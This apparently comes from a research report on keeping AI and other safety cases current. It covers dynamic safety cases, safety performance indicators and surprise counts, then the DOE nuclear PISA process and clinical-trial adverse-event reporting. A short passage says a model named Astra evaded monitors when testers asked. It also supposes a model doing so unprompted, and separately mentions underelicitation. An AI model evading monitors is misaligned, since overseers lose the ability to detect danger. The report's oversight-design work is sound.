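An SPI detects changes in the world, but a company also changes its own system, and a software update can invalidate a test result that the safety case depends on. Wagner and Cârlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, propose a "live" safety case for vehicles that handles both kinds of change. Its claims link directly to the latest test results and design documents. If one of these changes, software finds the affected parts of the argument.

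Later that year, Cârlan and other colleagues proposed a version for AI developers, the Dynamic Safety Case Management System, in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024). It would help a developer write a safety case and then partly automate its revision, using SPIs and Checkable Safety Arguments. In a Checkable Safety Argument, the links between claims and the records behind them are precise enough for a program to check. When a record no longer matches its description in the argument, the program marks the affected claims, and people decide what to do.

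Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the idea on the offensive-cyber template of Goemans and colleagues. In an invented example of how the marking might work, one claim in the argument is that the model scored below the baseline on a set of hacking exercises. The developer trains the model further, repeats the exercises, and records a score above the baseline. The program detects the mismatch and marks the claim about the exercises, then each claim that depends on it, up to the top claim. It doesn't mark the separate claim about watching for novel attacks, because that claim doesn't depend on the score.

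SPIs would cover events that don't change the developer's own records. For example, a developer could detect underelicitation with an SPI that tracks the best score anyone outside the company has reached with the same model on the same exercises, with the developer's own score as the threshold. If a hobbyist with a cleverer set-up beats that score, the SPI is breached even though the model hasn't changed.

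Assumptions about the rest of the world could have SPIs too. Clymer and colleagues note that the non-AI steps of a harmful plan may become easier over time. For a cyber argument, a developer could track what criminals charge for access to hacked company networks. If the price fell sharply, novices could skip the hardest step, and the same amount of help from the model might lead to more harm.

The demonstration shows that a cyber safety argument can be written in this form. It provides little evidence of how well the system would work after release, because a template has no users or incidents from which to measure how many marks would be false alarms, or how often a real defeat would leave every claim unmarked. Cârlan and colleagues left developing and implementing the system as further work, and they warned that the initial argument still has to be correct. If a developer links a claim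 to the wrong evidence, the program will check the wrong thing.

There seems to be no published account from 2025 or 2026 of an AI developer running such a system on a released model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) still lists the obstacles: too much incoming data, the computational difficulty of updating an argument automatically, and a lack of shared standards. Vehicle companies face some of the same difficulties. Wagner and Cârlan, whose employer offers tools for this work, say that writing SPIs and automating the analysis of changes are time-consuming and challenging.

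Developers haven't settled the simpler question of what threshold to use either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commends Google DeepMind for saying that it may update a safety case if monitoring shows this is necessary, but asks for more detail on what would count as necessary. An SPI would supply that detail, even if a person checked it by hand once a week.

Checking by hand may be too slow for AI agents, though. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) observes that an agent's code, prompts and tools can all change so fast that the safety case is hard to maintain by hand. A car company at least decides when to send out an update, but the office assistant's plug-in was added by an employee without the firm deciding on it.

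### Failures that nobody thought of

The main objection to SPIs is that somebody has to choose them in advance. Ratiu and colleagues list this among the challenges to their own argument, saying that the system may be so complex, and the world so changeable, that no set of SPIs is good enough. They add that a large safety case has more claims than anyone can feasibly measure.

The objection is right but easy to overstate. Someone must foresee the symptom that an SPI measures, but not every cause of that symptom. The company in the example above had to think of raincoats to write its third SPI, but its second, on the camera's misses, would also respond to carnival costumes, low sun or a dirty lens without anyone having thought of them. Building on this idea, Diaz and Woon (2022), in *DRSPI*, propose to monitor leading SPIs in real time on the lower claims of a vehicle's safety case, and to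 give each SPI a way of adjusting the car's behaviour when performance drops. The car could then respond to an unfamiliar situation before anyone had worked out what caused the drop.

SPIs still miss failures whose symptoms nobody measures. Ratiu and colleagues suggest meta-SPIs, which measure whether the other SPIs work. The most useful one counts losses without any breach lower down in the safety case. If a robotaxi hits a cyclist while every measurement of its sensors and software is within limits, the set of SPIs has a gap. Another counts repeat breaches that arrive before anyone has finished analysing the previous one, a sign that the safety team can't keep up. Ratiu and colleagues had not yet tried meta-SPIs on a real fleet, and the first one can't reveal a gap until somebody has suffered a loss.

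In *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), Koopman answers the objection by proposing to count surprises, which are things the designers didn't know they had to handle. The idea comes from software testing, where engineers use the number of bugs found each week to estimate how many remain. If a car stops in the middle of a junction because nobody had considered a traffic light on the back of a lorry, that is a surprise. Failing to stop for a red light because of a programming mistake is only a bug, since everyone knew the car should stop. The company can make the count an SPI by setting a limit on the rate of surprises and attaching it to the claim that its list of hazards is nearly complete.

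This works because it doesn't require anyone to guess what the next surprise will be. But a low count doesn't show that surprises will be rare across a large fleet. If the company tests for 100,000 hours without a surprise, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about three per 100,000 hours. If its 1,000 robotaxis each drive ten hours a day, they cover 10,000 hours daily, so the fleet could still meet a new surprise every three or four days.

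The count also depends on who does the sorting. Koopman wants someone to analyse each candidate, since a safety driver may take over for many reasons and only some of them reveal a gap in the requirements. A company that wants a low count can classify doubtful cases as bugs. Drug regulators limit this discretion by checking each reaction against a written list to decide whether it is new.

A surprise indicator gives less guidance than an ordinary SPI when it is breached. A breach shows that the company's list of hazards has more gaps than expected, but the company has to investigate the individual surprises to find out which claims the gaps affect.

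AI developers could count surprises too. The office assistant's unexplained notes in a shared folder would be one. Koopman's condition is that people actively look for surprises, including odd behaviour that did no harm. This is harder to meet with a model that can evade monitors, as Astra sometimes did when OpenAI's testers asked it to. If a model did so unprompted, developers would record fewer surprises as it became more dangerous. The count also needs a long run with roughly the same system, so a developer that replaces its model every few months must restart much of the count each time.

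## US nuclear facilities: declaring that the safety analysis may be inadequate

SPIs cover only the problems that somebody anticipated. The US Department of Energy uses a broader trigger at its nuclear facilities, which include weapons plants, plutonium laboratories and waste stores. The contractor that runs a facility must act as soon as it learns, from any source, that the facility's safety analysis may be wrong. The Department calls this situation a potential inadequacy of the safety analysis, or PISA.

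The contractor makes its case for safety in a documented safety analysis, which covers the conditions in the facility, the limits for operating it safely, and the controls that protect workers, the public and the environment. Much of the analysis relies on bounding. For example, analysts study a fire at least as bad as any they expect, rather than every possible fire, and show that the controls can handle it. If a worse fire turns out to be possible, the analysis is no longer bounding.

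The rule on PISAs is section 830.203 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which FindLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process* reproduces in full. A contractor that "discovers or is made aware of" a PISA must:

1. put or keep the facility in a safe condition until someone has completed an evaluation of the safety of the situation;
2. notify the Department;
3. determine whether there is an unreviewed safety question, and promptly tell the Department the result;
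4. submit the safety evaluation to the Department before lifting any restrictions imposed under the first duty.

An unreviewed safety question is a situation that goes beyond what the Department has approved, for example because an accident could be more likely than the analysis assumed. The Department adapted its process for these questions from that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates commercial power stations.

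### How little doubt is enough

The rule applies if the analysis "potentially may not be bounding or may be otherwise inadequate". The Department of Energy's *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (Guide 424.1-1C, 2022) says the contractor doesn't need to find an actual inadequacy before declaring a PISA. *PISA Process*, Sandia National Laboratories' 2010 training slides, told staff, "You don't have to prove a problem". A declaration therefore reopens the safety argument without establishing that any of its claims have been defeated. "Potentially may not" is a much lower threshold than "materially undermined", the wording in the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers.

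The doubt can be slight, but it has to concern something that the analysis relies on. The Sandia slides include these examples:

| Discovery | Start the PISA process? |
|---|---|
| A door is 2.25 inches thick, but the analysis gives 2 inches | No |
| An eyewash station comes from a different manufacturer | No |
| Someone has cut a hole in a fire wall that the analysis relies on | Yes |
| A replacement safety valve works more slowly than the original | Yes |
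| There are explosives where the analysis assumed none | Yes |

A low threshold works only if contractors are willing to declare. Mitchell (2011), in *Best Practices in Support of Implementing the revised DOE USQ Guide*, reminded them that the P in PISA stands for "potential" and argued that a declaration should not be treated as a sign of poor performance, though failing to use the process properly might be. Mitchell, who chaired a contractors' group on the subject, warned that officials might not know this when they wrote financial incentives into a contract. A contractor that loses money for each declaration has a reason to decide that its doubts are not serious enough to declare.

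### Three ways in

The Department's Guide lists three sources of a PISA. The first is a discrepant as-found condition, meaning the facility differs from its description in the analysis. The office assistant's calendar plug-in would fall here even though nothing had gone wrong yet, because the monitor no longer covered every action. The second is an operational event, such as a fire that spreads faster than the analysts' model predicted. The third is new information, which may come from outside the facility and includes the discovery of an error.

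An equipment failure isn't automatically a potential inadequacy of the safety analysis (PISA). If the analysis already assumes that a pump will sometimes break down, the contractor can repair it without declaring a PISA. But if a kind of corrosion that the analysis didn't allow for stops the pump from doing its safety job, the contractor should declare one, since other pumps may be corroding in the same way.

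One of the Guide's examples is a facility whose safety analysis assumes three pumps. If those pumps supplied the fire sprinklers and an engineer found only two, the contractor would immediately ban welding and post a fire watch, then tell the Department, before anyone had worked out whether two pumps were enough. The Guide notes that the rule doesn't strictly fix the order of the four duties, but the precautions must last until the evaluation is complete, so the contractor can't wait for the evaluation before taking them.

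The words "as appropriate" in the rule give the contractor some choice of precautions. The contractor might stop one kind of work, shut down part of the building, or keep operating if it can show that the equipment still does its job. The Department doesn't have to approve these first restrictions, but it can order stricter ones.

### The six questions

Next comes the formal determination. Reviewers ask whether a change could:

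1. make an accident in the analysis more likely;
2. make the consequences of such an accident worse;
3. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more likely;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction worse;
5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the analysis doesn't cover;
6. create the possibility of a type of malfunction that the analysis doesn't cover.

One "yes" makes the determination positive. The questions were meant for proposed changes, so for a PISA the reviewers treat the present condition as if it were a proposed change. In the example, they ask what would happen if someone proposed removing the third pump. If two pumps can still supply the water that the analysis assumes, with the same reliability, every answer may be "no". If they can't, a fire could do more damage than the analysis allows, and the answer to the second question is "yes".

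The first four questions require a discernible increase. Many analyses sort accidents into broad frequency classes, such as "unlikely" and "extremely unlikely", and a move to a more frequent class counts. So does an obvious deterioration within a class, such as exposing a safety switch to harsher conditions than its makers tested it for. Reviewers don't have to rule out every imaginable small increase, so the threshold is higher here than at the start of the process.

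The last two questions test for novelty. A digital controller may be more reliable overall than the mechanical one it replaces and still fail in a way that nobody analysed, which would be enough for a "yes".

A positive determination means that the Department, not just the contractor, must approve the final action. It doesn't mean that the facility is unsafe. If the determination is negative, the contractor could have made the same change on its own authority. It must still submit a safety evaluation before lifting any restrictions, but it doesn't need the Department's approval.

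The rules define an unreviewed safety question partly as a situation in which the analysis may be inadequate. Read literally, this means every PISA would automatically count as one, and this step would be pointless. The Guide avoids this by using the six questions to separate PISAs that need the Department's approval from those that don't.

The 2022 edition recommends a limit of seven calendar days for investigating new information, another seven for the determination, and 30 for the safety evaluation if the determination is positive. That makes 44 days at most, unless the Department allows more time or the contractor has put the facility in a mode where the problem poses no hazard. If a contractor needs to operate outside the approved analysis for longer than about a month, it can ask the Department to approve a justification for continued operation, which includes temporary controls and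 lasts no more than 12 months.

### Information that is not yet "mature"

The rule sets no limit on how long a contractor may take to decide whether it has a PISA. In 2020, the recommended limit was still "hours to days but not weeks". The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Complex-Wide Implementation of the Potential Inadequacy of the Safety Analysis Process* (2020) examined how contractors had interpreted that limit. The Board is a federal body that reviews safety at the Department's defence facilities and can recommend changes but not impose them. Its staff finished the review in May 2020, and the Board sent it to the Energy Secretary in July.

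The staff compared procedures at 11 sites: Hanford, Idaho, Los Alamos, Livermore, Nevada, Oak Ridge, Pantex, Sandia, Savannah River, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant and Y-12. They also collected timings from four of them. This table covers the time between new information and a decision on whether to declare that the safety analysis may be inadequate, during periods of two to three years between 2016 and 2020.

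| Site | Cases | Average time | Slowest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 80 | 13.9 days | 12 took more than 15 days, one of them 44 |
| Pantex | 54 | 7.4 days | 39, 44 and 60 days |
| Y-12 | 50 | 9.0 days | 47 and 109 days |
| Savannah River | 22 | 2.6 days | All within the site's limit |

Savannah River looks fastest partly because it started counting the delay only when someone signed the description of the problem on a form. In one case the site recorded a delay of zero days, though its staff had discovered the issue about nine days before the declaration.

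The time limits also had little to do with the danger. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant allowed three business days, although none of the accidents in its analysis could give the public a dose above the Department's guideline, even without safeguards. Pantex, where doses from some accidents could far exceed the guideline, allowed ten business days. The waste plant told the staff that it had chosen its short limit to avoid disrupting shipments, not for safety.

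Pantex had seven business days to judge whether new information was "mature" and three more to decide whether to declare a PISA. Over two years it considered 98 pieces of new information and judged 54 of them mature. It also declared 54 PISAs in almost exactly the same period, so the judgement of maturity seems to have effectively decided whether Pantex declared one. Pantex generally treated a concern from a weapons design agency as mature only once the agency had sent a formal notification. The Board's staff had seen cases in which people at Pantex knew of a concern but operations continued because the formal notification hadn't arrived.

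Some test of this kind is reasonable because concerns can start as a colleague's hunch or a draft calculation, and many come to nothing. Los Alamos investigated 80 pieces of new information and declared 20 PISAs in the same period, so about three-quarters never led to a declaration. But when the possible loss is a release of plutonium, a one-in-four chance of a declaration could easily justify a minor precaution during the investigation. Under Sandia's 2010 procedure, staff considered such precautions only after they had judged the information mature, and they could keep investigating for as long as that took.

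In one case at Los Alamos, the delays added up to 65 days. On 11 June 2018, the Board's staff raised concerns about the dose conversion factors for a type of plutonium oxide. These factors are used to convert an amount of plutonium taken into the body into a radiation dose, so if they are too low, the analysis understates the harm from every accident calculated with them. The laboratory held several internal meetings and entered its formal process on 18 July, after 37 days. It declared a PISA and restricted operations on 15 August.

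The formal stage took 28 days, nearly twice the laboratory's own limit of 15. The informal phase before it lasted 37 days and didn't count towards any limit. The Board's staff considered this phase contrary to the rule, which applies from when a contractor becomes aware of a PISA. If the remaining steps took the average time for Los Alamos, the determination would have followed at the end of August and the safety evaluation in early October, almost four months after the first discussion.

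The staff also found a gap in reporting. Until October 2017, contractors had to report each PISA in a system that the Department's headquarters could read. The Department then dropped this requirement, and most sites began informing only the Department's local office, often by email or telephone. Headquarters could therefore miss a pattern across several sites.

### What the Department changed

The Board had sent the review for information only, so the Department responded to it as part of a dispute over a wider set of recommendations. The Department initially rejected most of them. In September 2021, it agreed to establish clear requirements for unreviewed safety questions and to consider the review when writing them (Department of Energy, *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision*, 2021). It still maintained that its existing rules gave adequate protection.

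The new edition of the Guide followed in July 2022. Its seven-day limit for investigating new information is half the average time Los Alamos had been taking. It also recommends that contractors report each PISA in writing to a senior local manager and to the relevant Chief of Nuclear Safety. The Guide is only advice, but the rule requires contractors to follow a procedure the Department has approved. A contractor that writes the seven-day limit into its procedure must therefore keep to it.

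Two old problems could still recur under the new Guide. A contractor doesn't have to start deciding whether it has a PISA while the information is "unconfirmed or unverified", so an informal phase could still come before the seven days, although the Guide says the contractor should act more urgently the more serious the possible problem is. Sites that work on nuclear explosives may also set different reporting requirements if they need input from the weapon's designers. The need for that input was one cause of delay at Pantex.

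The Department planned to use the Guide as a reference when it wrote binding requirements, according to its *Implementation Plan for Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2020-1* (2022). The Department's list of letters about the recommendation, last updated in June 2024, doesn't mention any finished requirements for unreviewed safety questions. The 2022 edition of the Guide appears to be the latest, with one addition from 2023 on earthquakes. The Board was down to a single member by November 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB plans to remain active safety monitor, it stresses in DOE letter* (2025), so outside pressure for further changes has probably weakened.

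### When a new earthquake study counts

The Guide exempts new requirements and analytical methods. If a contractor adopts a better computer model that predicts a higher dose from the same accident, the contractor doesn't have to consider declaring a PISA for that reason alone. Without this exemption, every improvement in method could trigger restrictions, and contractors would have a reason to keep their old models. The exemption ends once it becomes apparent that the existing analysis may not be bounding.

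Contractors must review the seismic hazard at their more dangerous facilities at least every ten years and, if necessary, update the estimate of how often shaking of a given strength will occur. These updates are a hard case because they can combine new data, new models and new methods. Suppose the safety analysis shows that a wall can withstand shaking of 0.3 g, the maximum required under the old study, and a new study raises that requirement to 0.45 g. The contractor has changed its method, but it has also learned that the wall may not be strong enough.

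The Department's nuclear safety office at first considered only the method. It likened a new seismic study to a new accident model and concluded that the exemption applied. Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board disagreed in *Seismic Hazard Assessments* (2021). They argued that the study improves knowledge of the hazard itself, an input to the safety analysis, and that the requirement to review the hazard was not new.

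The staff had found five sites where studies since 2007 had shown a greater hazard than the safety analysis assumed. Only Los Alamos declared a PISA at the time. At Pantex, a 2014 study found ground motions about 1.5 to 2.7 times as strong as those in the previous study. The contractor considered the results too conservative and waited for a new model, which it expected to lower them. Savannah River waited for the same model, which didn't arrive until 2019. Nevada's contractor couldn't explain why its predecessor had not declared a PISA after a 2007 study. Leone's *DNFSB Stands By Claim That Nevada Plutonium Storage Spot is At Risk* reports that the Board's chairman complained in 2019 that the Nevada facility "continues to operate without accounting for the increase in seismic hazard". The Department maintained that the plutonium there was safe.

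Livermore's experience is the best evidence for the staff's view. The lab updated its seismic study in 2016 and concluded that the hazard wouldn't affect its Building 332. Three years later, preliminary results from a structural assessment showed that an earthquake would damage parts of the building. Livermore then declared a PISA and took precautions, but it had operated the building for those three years without extra restrictions.

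The Department of Energy changed its position in stages. In December 2021, its *Response to DNFSB/TECH-47, Seismic Hazard Assessments* said that a PISA "may be declared" when a new assessment shows a greater hazard. The Board asked in June 2022 when contractors had to start the process. In a November 2022 letter, the Department answered that they must do so when they determine that the increase is "potentially not bounded by the safety analysis".

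The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) then reconciled this answer with the exemption. A contractor's decision that it needs a new seismic study is not a PISA. But if the study shows an increase that the safety analysis may not bound, the result is new information, and the contractor must follow the PISA process. If the problem is apparent before the study is finished, the contractor must follow the process then. This seems the right test, because a wall that is too weak is equally dangerous whether it was found through new data or a new method.

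The test still depends on the contractor's judgement. Livermore's contractor first concluded that the hazard wouldn't affect the building, so the new position might not have led to a declaration in 2016 either. A declaration may also change little at first, because the Department thinks restrictions are often unnecessary until engineers have studied how the building would respond, which can take years. It also expects seismic cases to miss the seven-day limit for the six-question determination. In the meantime, the Department at least knows about the problem, and the contractor must take precautions if it becomes clear that safety equipment could fail.

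At Los Alamos, the declaration did have early effects. After seismic updates in 2007 and 2009, the laboratory declared a PISA for the whole site, analyzed each facility qualitatively, and adopted precautions under a justification for continued operation. It later strengthened parts of its Plutonium Facility and some of the sealed gloveboxes used for work with molten plutonium. In 2021, engineers were still studying whether the building had other weaknesses. The clearest public end point came in 2023, about 14 years after the second update, when the Board closed its inquiry into the interim seismic risk at the Plutonium Facility by letter. In it, the Board praised the laboratory for estimating how likely the building was to fail across all potential earthquakes.

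## Medicines: was the adverse reaction expected?

The Department of Energy's reviewers have to judge for themselves whether an accident is of a type that the safety analysis doesn't cover. In a drug trial, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) answers a similar question by consulting a list of expected reactions, which European regulators call the reference safety information. The sponsor must report a serious reaction to the regulator within days if it isn't on the list, but doesn't normally have to report a listed one urgently.

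The claim is that the drug's expected benefits justify its foreseeable risks. An unforeseen reaction counts against it in a way that another case of a known reaction usually doesn't.

### Three questions about an adverse event

An adverse event is anything medically bad that happens to someone who has taken the drug, whatever the cause. The US rule is section 312.32 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which eCFR's *IND safety reporting* gives as it stood in July 2026. It asks three questions:

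1. Is the event serious? It is if it causes death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting incapacity or a birth defect. Doctors can also count an event that may require treatment to prevent one of these, such as a convulsion.
2. Is the drug suspected? It is if there is evidence to suggest that the drug caused the event. Proof isn't necessary.
3. Is the event unexpected? It is if the list doesn't include it, or doesn't include it in so specific or severe a form.

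The sponsor must report urgently only if all three answers are "yes". A headache can be severe enough to stop someone working without counting as "serious", because it doesn't put the patient in hospital. An event is "life-threatening" only if the patient was at risk of death at the time, so the rule leaves out some near misses, such as an event that would have been deadly in a worse form.

A US sponsor has 15 calendar days to report, or seven if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. The seven days start when the sponsor first receives the information, but the 15 days start when it determines that the event qualifies. A sponsor that took six weeks to decide could still meet the 15-day limit, though it must also review safety information promptly. Nuclear contractors had similar freedom in the informal phase before their time limits began.

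The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation also sets limits of seven and 15 days, and CT Toolkit's *Adverse Event Reporting*, a flow chart for UK trials, gives the same limits. Under *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014, Annex III* (2014), the time limit starts once the sponsor has the minimum information for a report. If a report on a fatal or life-threatening reaction is still incomplete after seven days, the sponsor has another eight days to complete it.

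An urgent report doesn't establish that the drug caused harm. Under the US rule, a sponsor may deny that the drug caused the reaction even while reporting it, much as a nuclear contractor can declare a PISA without finding a real inadequacy. The sponsor must also identify its earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse what the new case means in light of them.

### Who decides that the drug is suspected

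In Europe, the investigator (the doctor or other professional running the trial at one site) usually judges whether an event is serious and whether the drug may have caused it. The sponsor usually judges whether the event was expected. The European Commission's *Clinical Trials Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 Questions & Answers* (2025) lets the sponsor change the investigator's judgment from "unrelated" to "related", but not the reverse. This stops a sponsor from avoiding an urgent report by rejecting the investigator's suspicion.

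The US rule requires evidence for suspecting that the drug caused the event, and gives examples. One case can be enough if the event is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels. One or more cases can also be enough for an event, such as a ruptured tendon, that drugs don't commonly cause but that is otherwise rare in the people taking the drug. *New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (2011) argued that some of these assessments require the whole safety database, which no single investigator can see.

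Both approaches make sense, because the investigator knows the patient and the sponsor knows about the other patients. The European approach probably produces more false alarms, since a single doctor's suspicion is enough, whereas the US approach relies more on the sponsor to recognise a pattern.

### "Expected" means "on the list"

Under the EU's Annex III, a reaction is expected only on the basis of events already observed with the active substance. Neither the drug's predicted effects nor the patient's disease can make it expected in this sense, though a doctor might call a reaction expected because the drug's chemistry predicts it.

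No doctor would be surprised if a patient taking a drug that suppresses the immune system caught pneumonia. But if shingles is the only infection on the drug's list of expected reactions, the pneumonia counts as unexpected. If it is also serious and the investigator suspects the drug caused it, the sponsor must report it urgently.

The list's purpose is to determine which serious reactions need urgent reports, but people in the industry have often misunderstood this. MHRA's *Reference Safety Information II* (2017), a post by inspectors at the UK medicines regulator, describes asking participants about the list's purpose on two days. On each day, more than 80% wrongly answered that it was to set out a drug's safety information for investigators in one place.

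The regulators' guidance may have contributed to the confusion. In 2013, a group of European regulators asked for all observed reactions, including non-serious ones (CTFG, 2013). The group replaced this guidance in late 2017 (Safety Observer, *Reference Safety Information in Clinical Trials*, 2018). The new version limited the list in the investigator's brochure, which tells investigators what is known about the drug, to expected serious reactions (FAMHP, *Publication of the updated CTFG Q&A Reference Safety Information (RSI) document*).

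Even a listed reaction can be unexpected if the patient has a more severe or more specific form of it. The first two rows below come from the US rule and the others from the European Commission's guidance.

| On the list | What happened | Why it is unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Raised liver enzymes or hepatitis | Hepatic necrosis (death of liver tissue) | More severe |
| Cerebral vascular accident (a stroke) | Cerebral thromboembolism (a stroke caused by a travelling clot) | More specific |
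| A temporary rise in liver test results | A rise lasting several months | More severe |
| Sepsis | Septic shock | More severe |
| Exfoliative dermatitis (peeling skin) | Stevens-Johnson syndrome | Both |

Specificity matters because a precise diagnosis can show how the drug causes harm. Doctors prevent clots and inflamed blood vessels in different ways, so they can't tell from an entry for strokes in general which precaution to take.

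Two terms are synonyms if they describe the same medical phenomenon, and the sponsor has to decide whether they do. The line between a synonym and a more specific reaction can look arbitrary. The European Commission treats "right upper lobe pneumonia" as a synonym of "pneumonia", although it specifies the part of the lung, but requires separate entries for different forms of rash.

A reaction known only for the drug's class is also unexpected. Suppose the investigator's brochure says that drugs of this type can rupture tendons, but nobody has yet seen a rupture with this drug. The first rupture is unexpected under both the US and European rules. If it counted as expected, the first sign that this drug can also rupture tendons would not need an urgent report.

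### One drug, from a listed reaction to a hidden trend

The European Commission's guidance includes a sample list for an invented drug that 328 patients have taken. Twelve of them had a serious rise in ALT, a liver enzyme that leaks into the blood when the liver is damaged. Suppose hepatic necrosis is not on the list, and the sponsor now gives the drug to another 1,000 patients at 50 hospitals.

| Event in the new trial | Serious? | Suspected? | Unexpected? | Urgent report? |
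|---|---|---|---|---|
| A severe headache, treated at home | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A hospital stay after another driver hits the patient's car | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A hospital stay for raised ALT | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Life-threatening hepatic necrosis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within seven days |

The sponsor still includes the patient with raised ALT in its annual safety report. It must report the patient with necrosis urgently because the list mentions only raised ALT. If a second patient develops necrosis a month later, the sponsor must report that case urgently too, since one earlier case doesn't normally justify adding necrosis to the list.

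Suppose that 70 of the 1,000 patients go to hospital with raised ALT. The earlier trial had 12 cases among 328 patients (3.7%), so the sponsor should have expected about 37 cases. Each hospital has seen only one or two, and each case is expected when judged alone. A sponsor that only compared individual cases with the list would never send an urgent report, even though the rate had almost doubled.

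The US rule requires sponsors to report any "clinically important increase" in the rate of a serious suspected reaction over the listed rate. The European Commission says that a listed reaction becomes unexpected if the sponsor's analysis shows that it occurs more often than listed.

The sponsor has to ask whether chance could explain the number, as with the rate claims in a cyber safety argument. Seventy cases would be almost impossible if the true rate were exactly 3.7%, but that estimate comes from only 12 cases and may be too low. If the true rates were equal, chance variation in both trials would still produce a gap this large only a few per cent of the time. The new trial may also have recruited patients with weaker livers, or tested their blood more often. The investigation should examine these possibilities, but the sponsor shouldn't wait for certainty before reporting an increase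 that matters to patients.

A sponsor that checks only the frequency category on the list can miss a rise in the rate of a reaction, because the categories are broad. The sample list describes bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, as "rare", which means at least one patient in 10,000 but fewer than one in 1,000. The rate could rise about eightfold, from one in 9,000 to one in 1,100, and still be "rare".

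### Events that the disease could have caused

Raised ALT was at least a suspected reaction, but some events are so common among the patients in a trial that no single case gives reason to suspect the drug. Suppose most patients in the new trial are over 70, and another 1,000 similar patients take a placebo. Thirty patients on the drug have heart attacks, compared with 15 on the placebo. An investigator who sees one of these heart attacks can't tell whether the patient would have had it anyway.

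The US rule therefore has a separate provision for aggregate analysis, in which the sponsor compares how often an event occurs among patients on the drug and in a control group from the same trial or an earlier one. If the analysis indicates that the event is more frequent among patients on the drug, the sponsor has evidence to suspect the drug. If the event is also serious and unexpected, the sponsor must report it.

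If the drug had no effect, each of the 45 heart attacks would be equally likely to fall in either group. The chance of 30 or more in the drug group would then be about 2%, which is reason to suspect the drug. But a sponsor that compared 50 kinds of event and treated every 2% result as a signal would expect about one false alarm from a harmless drug. Deciding in advance which events to compare helps, though a sponsor can't foresee them all.

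The comparison also creates a problem in a blinded trial, because someone has to break the blind to compare the groups. Patients and doctors don't know who is taking the drug, which keeps their hopes from influencing the results. Under the EU's Annex III, the sponsor may unblind a single patient with a possible unexpected reaction, while the people running the trial and analysing its results remain blinded.

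The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its latest guidance on these rules, *Sponsor Responsibilities*, on 16 December 2025. According to RAPS's *FDA finalizes safety reporting guidances*, the guidance gives sponsors more flexibility over who reviews the aggregate data, sets out what a safety monitoring plan should contain, and updates the advice on planned unblinding. One aim, according to RQA's *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025), is to reduce the number of reports on events that don't reflect a real change in risk. A regulator who receives thousands of reports on single heart attacks may find it harder to notice that the rate has doubled.

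Trials of treatments for deadly diseases need an exception to urgent reporting, because death may be the outcome that the trial measures. The EU allows the trial's protocol, its written plan, to name serious events that count as disease-related and don't need urgent reports. The US has a similar exception, but it doesn't cover a death that the drug appears to have caused in a recognisable way, such as a fatal allergic reaction. Without a comparison between groups, these exceptions could hide a drug that kills patients by worsening their disease. The European Commission asks for careful assessment if a drug appears to be doing this.

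Even if no adverse event has occurred in the trial, a US sponsor must also report findings from other studies, including animal tests, that suggest a significant risk to people taking the drug. Such a finding would ordinarily lead to a change in the trial's protocol, the information for patients or the investigator's brochure.

### Making the list longer

The sponsor writes the list of expected reactions and then uses it to decide which reactions to report. The EU's Annex III notes that changing the list changes the number of reactions that need urgent reports. A sponsor could therefore reduce its work, and face fewer difficult questions from regulators, by listing every reaction it can imagine.

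There is more evidence of bad lists than of deliberate padding. According to Citeline's *EU Clinical Trials Delayed By Poor Reference Safety Information*, regulators' objections to companies' lists have delayed a number of trials. MHRA's *Reference Safety Information for the Stakeholder Engagement Meeting March 2016* said that major or critical inspection findings about these lists were common. But a sponsor that mistook the list for a general safety summary would also have made it too long, and the answers to the MHRA's question suggest that many people made this mistake.

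European guidance makes it hard to pad the list of expected reactions. The EU's version dates from January 2025, and the UK's *Clinical trials for medicines*, written for rules that took effect on 28 April 2026, is very similar. Both normally require that a reaction has occurred more than once and that there is reasonable evidence that the drug caused it, so even two cases aren't enough without a proper assessment. This keeps rare reactions off the list for a long time. If a drug causes a reaction in one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing it twice among 328 patients is about 4%.

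A sponsor also cannot list a broad category. "Infections" would cover everything from shingles to sepsis, so the guidance requires specific terms from a standard medical dictionary. It also requires a frequency. The UK guidance rejects "not known" as a frequency because nobody could tell whether a reaction had become more common. For reactions seen only after a drug went on sale, the sponsor can give the number of cases instead.

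Sponsors should usually treat a fatal reaction as unexpected, even if the drug has caused deaths before. In the EU, the only exception is for drugs already on the market whose official product information clearly says they can cause that fatal reaction. Whether a reaction counts as unexpected therefore depends partly on how severe it is. Without this rule, a sponsor could list a fatal reaction as expected and stop sending urgent reports of deaths from it.

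The sponsor also can't use a new list until regulators have approved it. The European Commission recommends one update a year, and the list in force when a reaction occurred continues to apply to that case. A sponsor therefore can't make a reaction count as expected by adding it to the list afterwards. Adding a serious reaction removes the need for some urgent reports later, but the sponsor should also update its statement of benefits and risks, reconsider whether the trial is still justified, and propose ways to protect patients.

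Within these limits, the sponsor still decides what counts as reasonable evidence that the drug caused a reaction, subject to the regulator's approval. It also decides whether a new case is the same medical phenomenon as a listed one. Early in a drug's development, a strict list may be empty, so every serious suspected reaction needs an urgent report, including many that will turn out to have another cause. That burden seems reasonable while only a few hundred people have taken the drug.

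The EU version appears to be current. HPRA's *New and updated clinical trial guidelines published in EudraLex Volume 10* (2025) describes a batch of updated trial guidance from October 2025, which contained no new document on reference safety information. However, the law behind the EU version may change. Council of the EU's *Consolidated version of proposed amendments to the Biotech Act* (2026) sets out amendments to the Clinical Trials Regulation that the Commission proposed in December 2025.

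### What a list for an AI model would need

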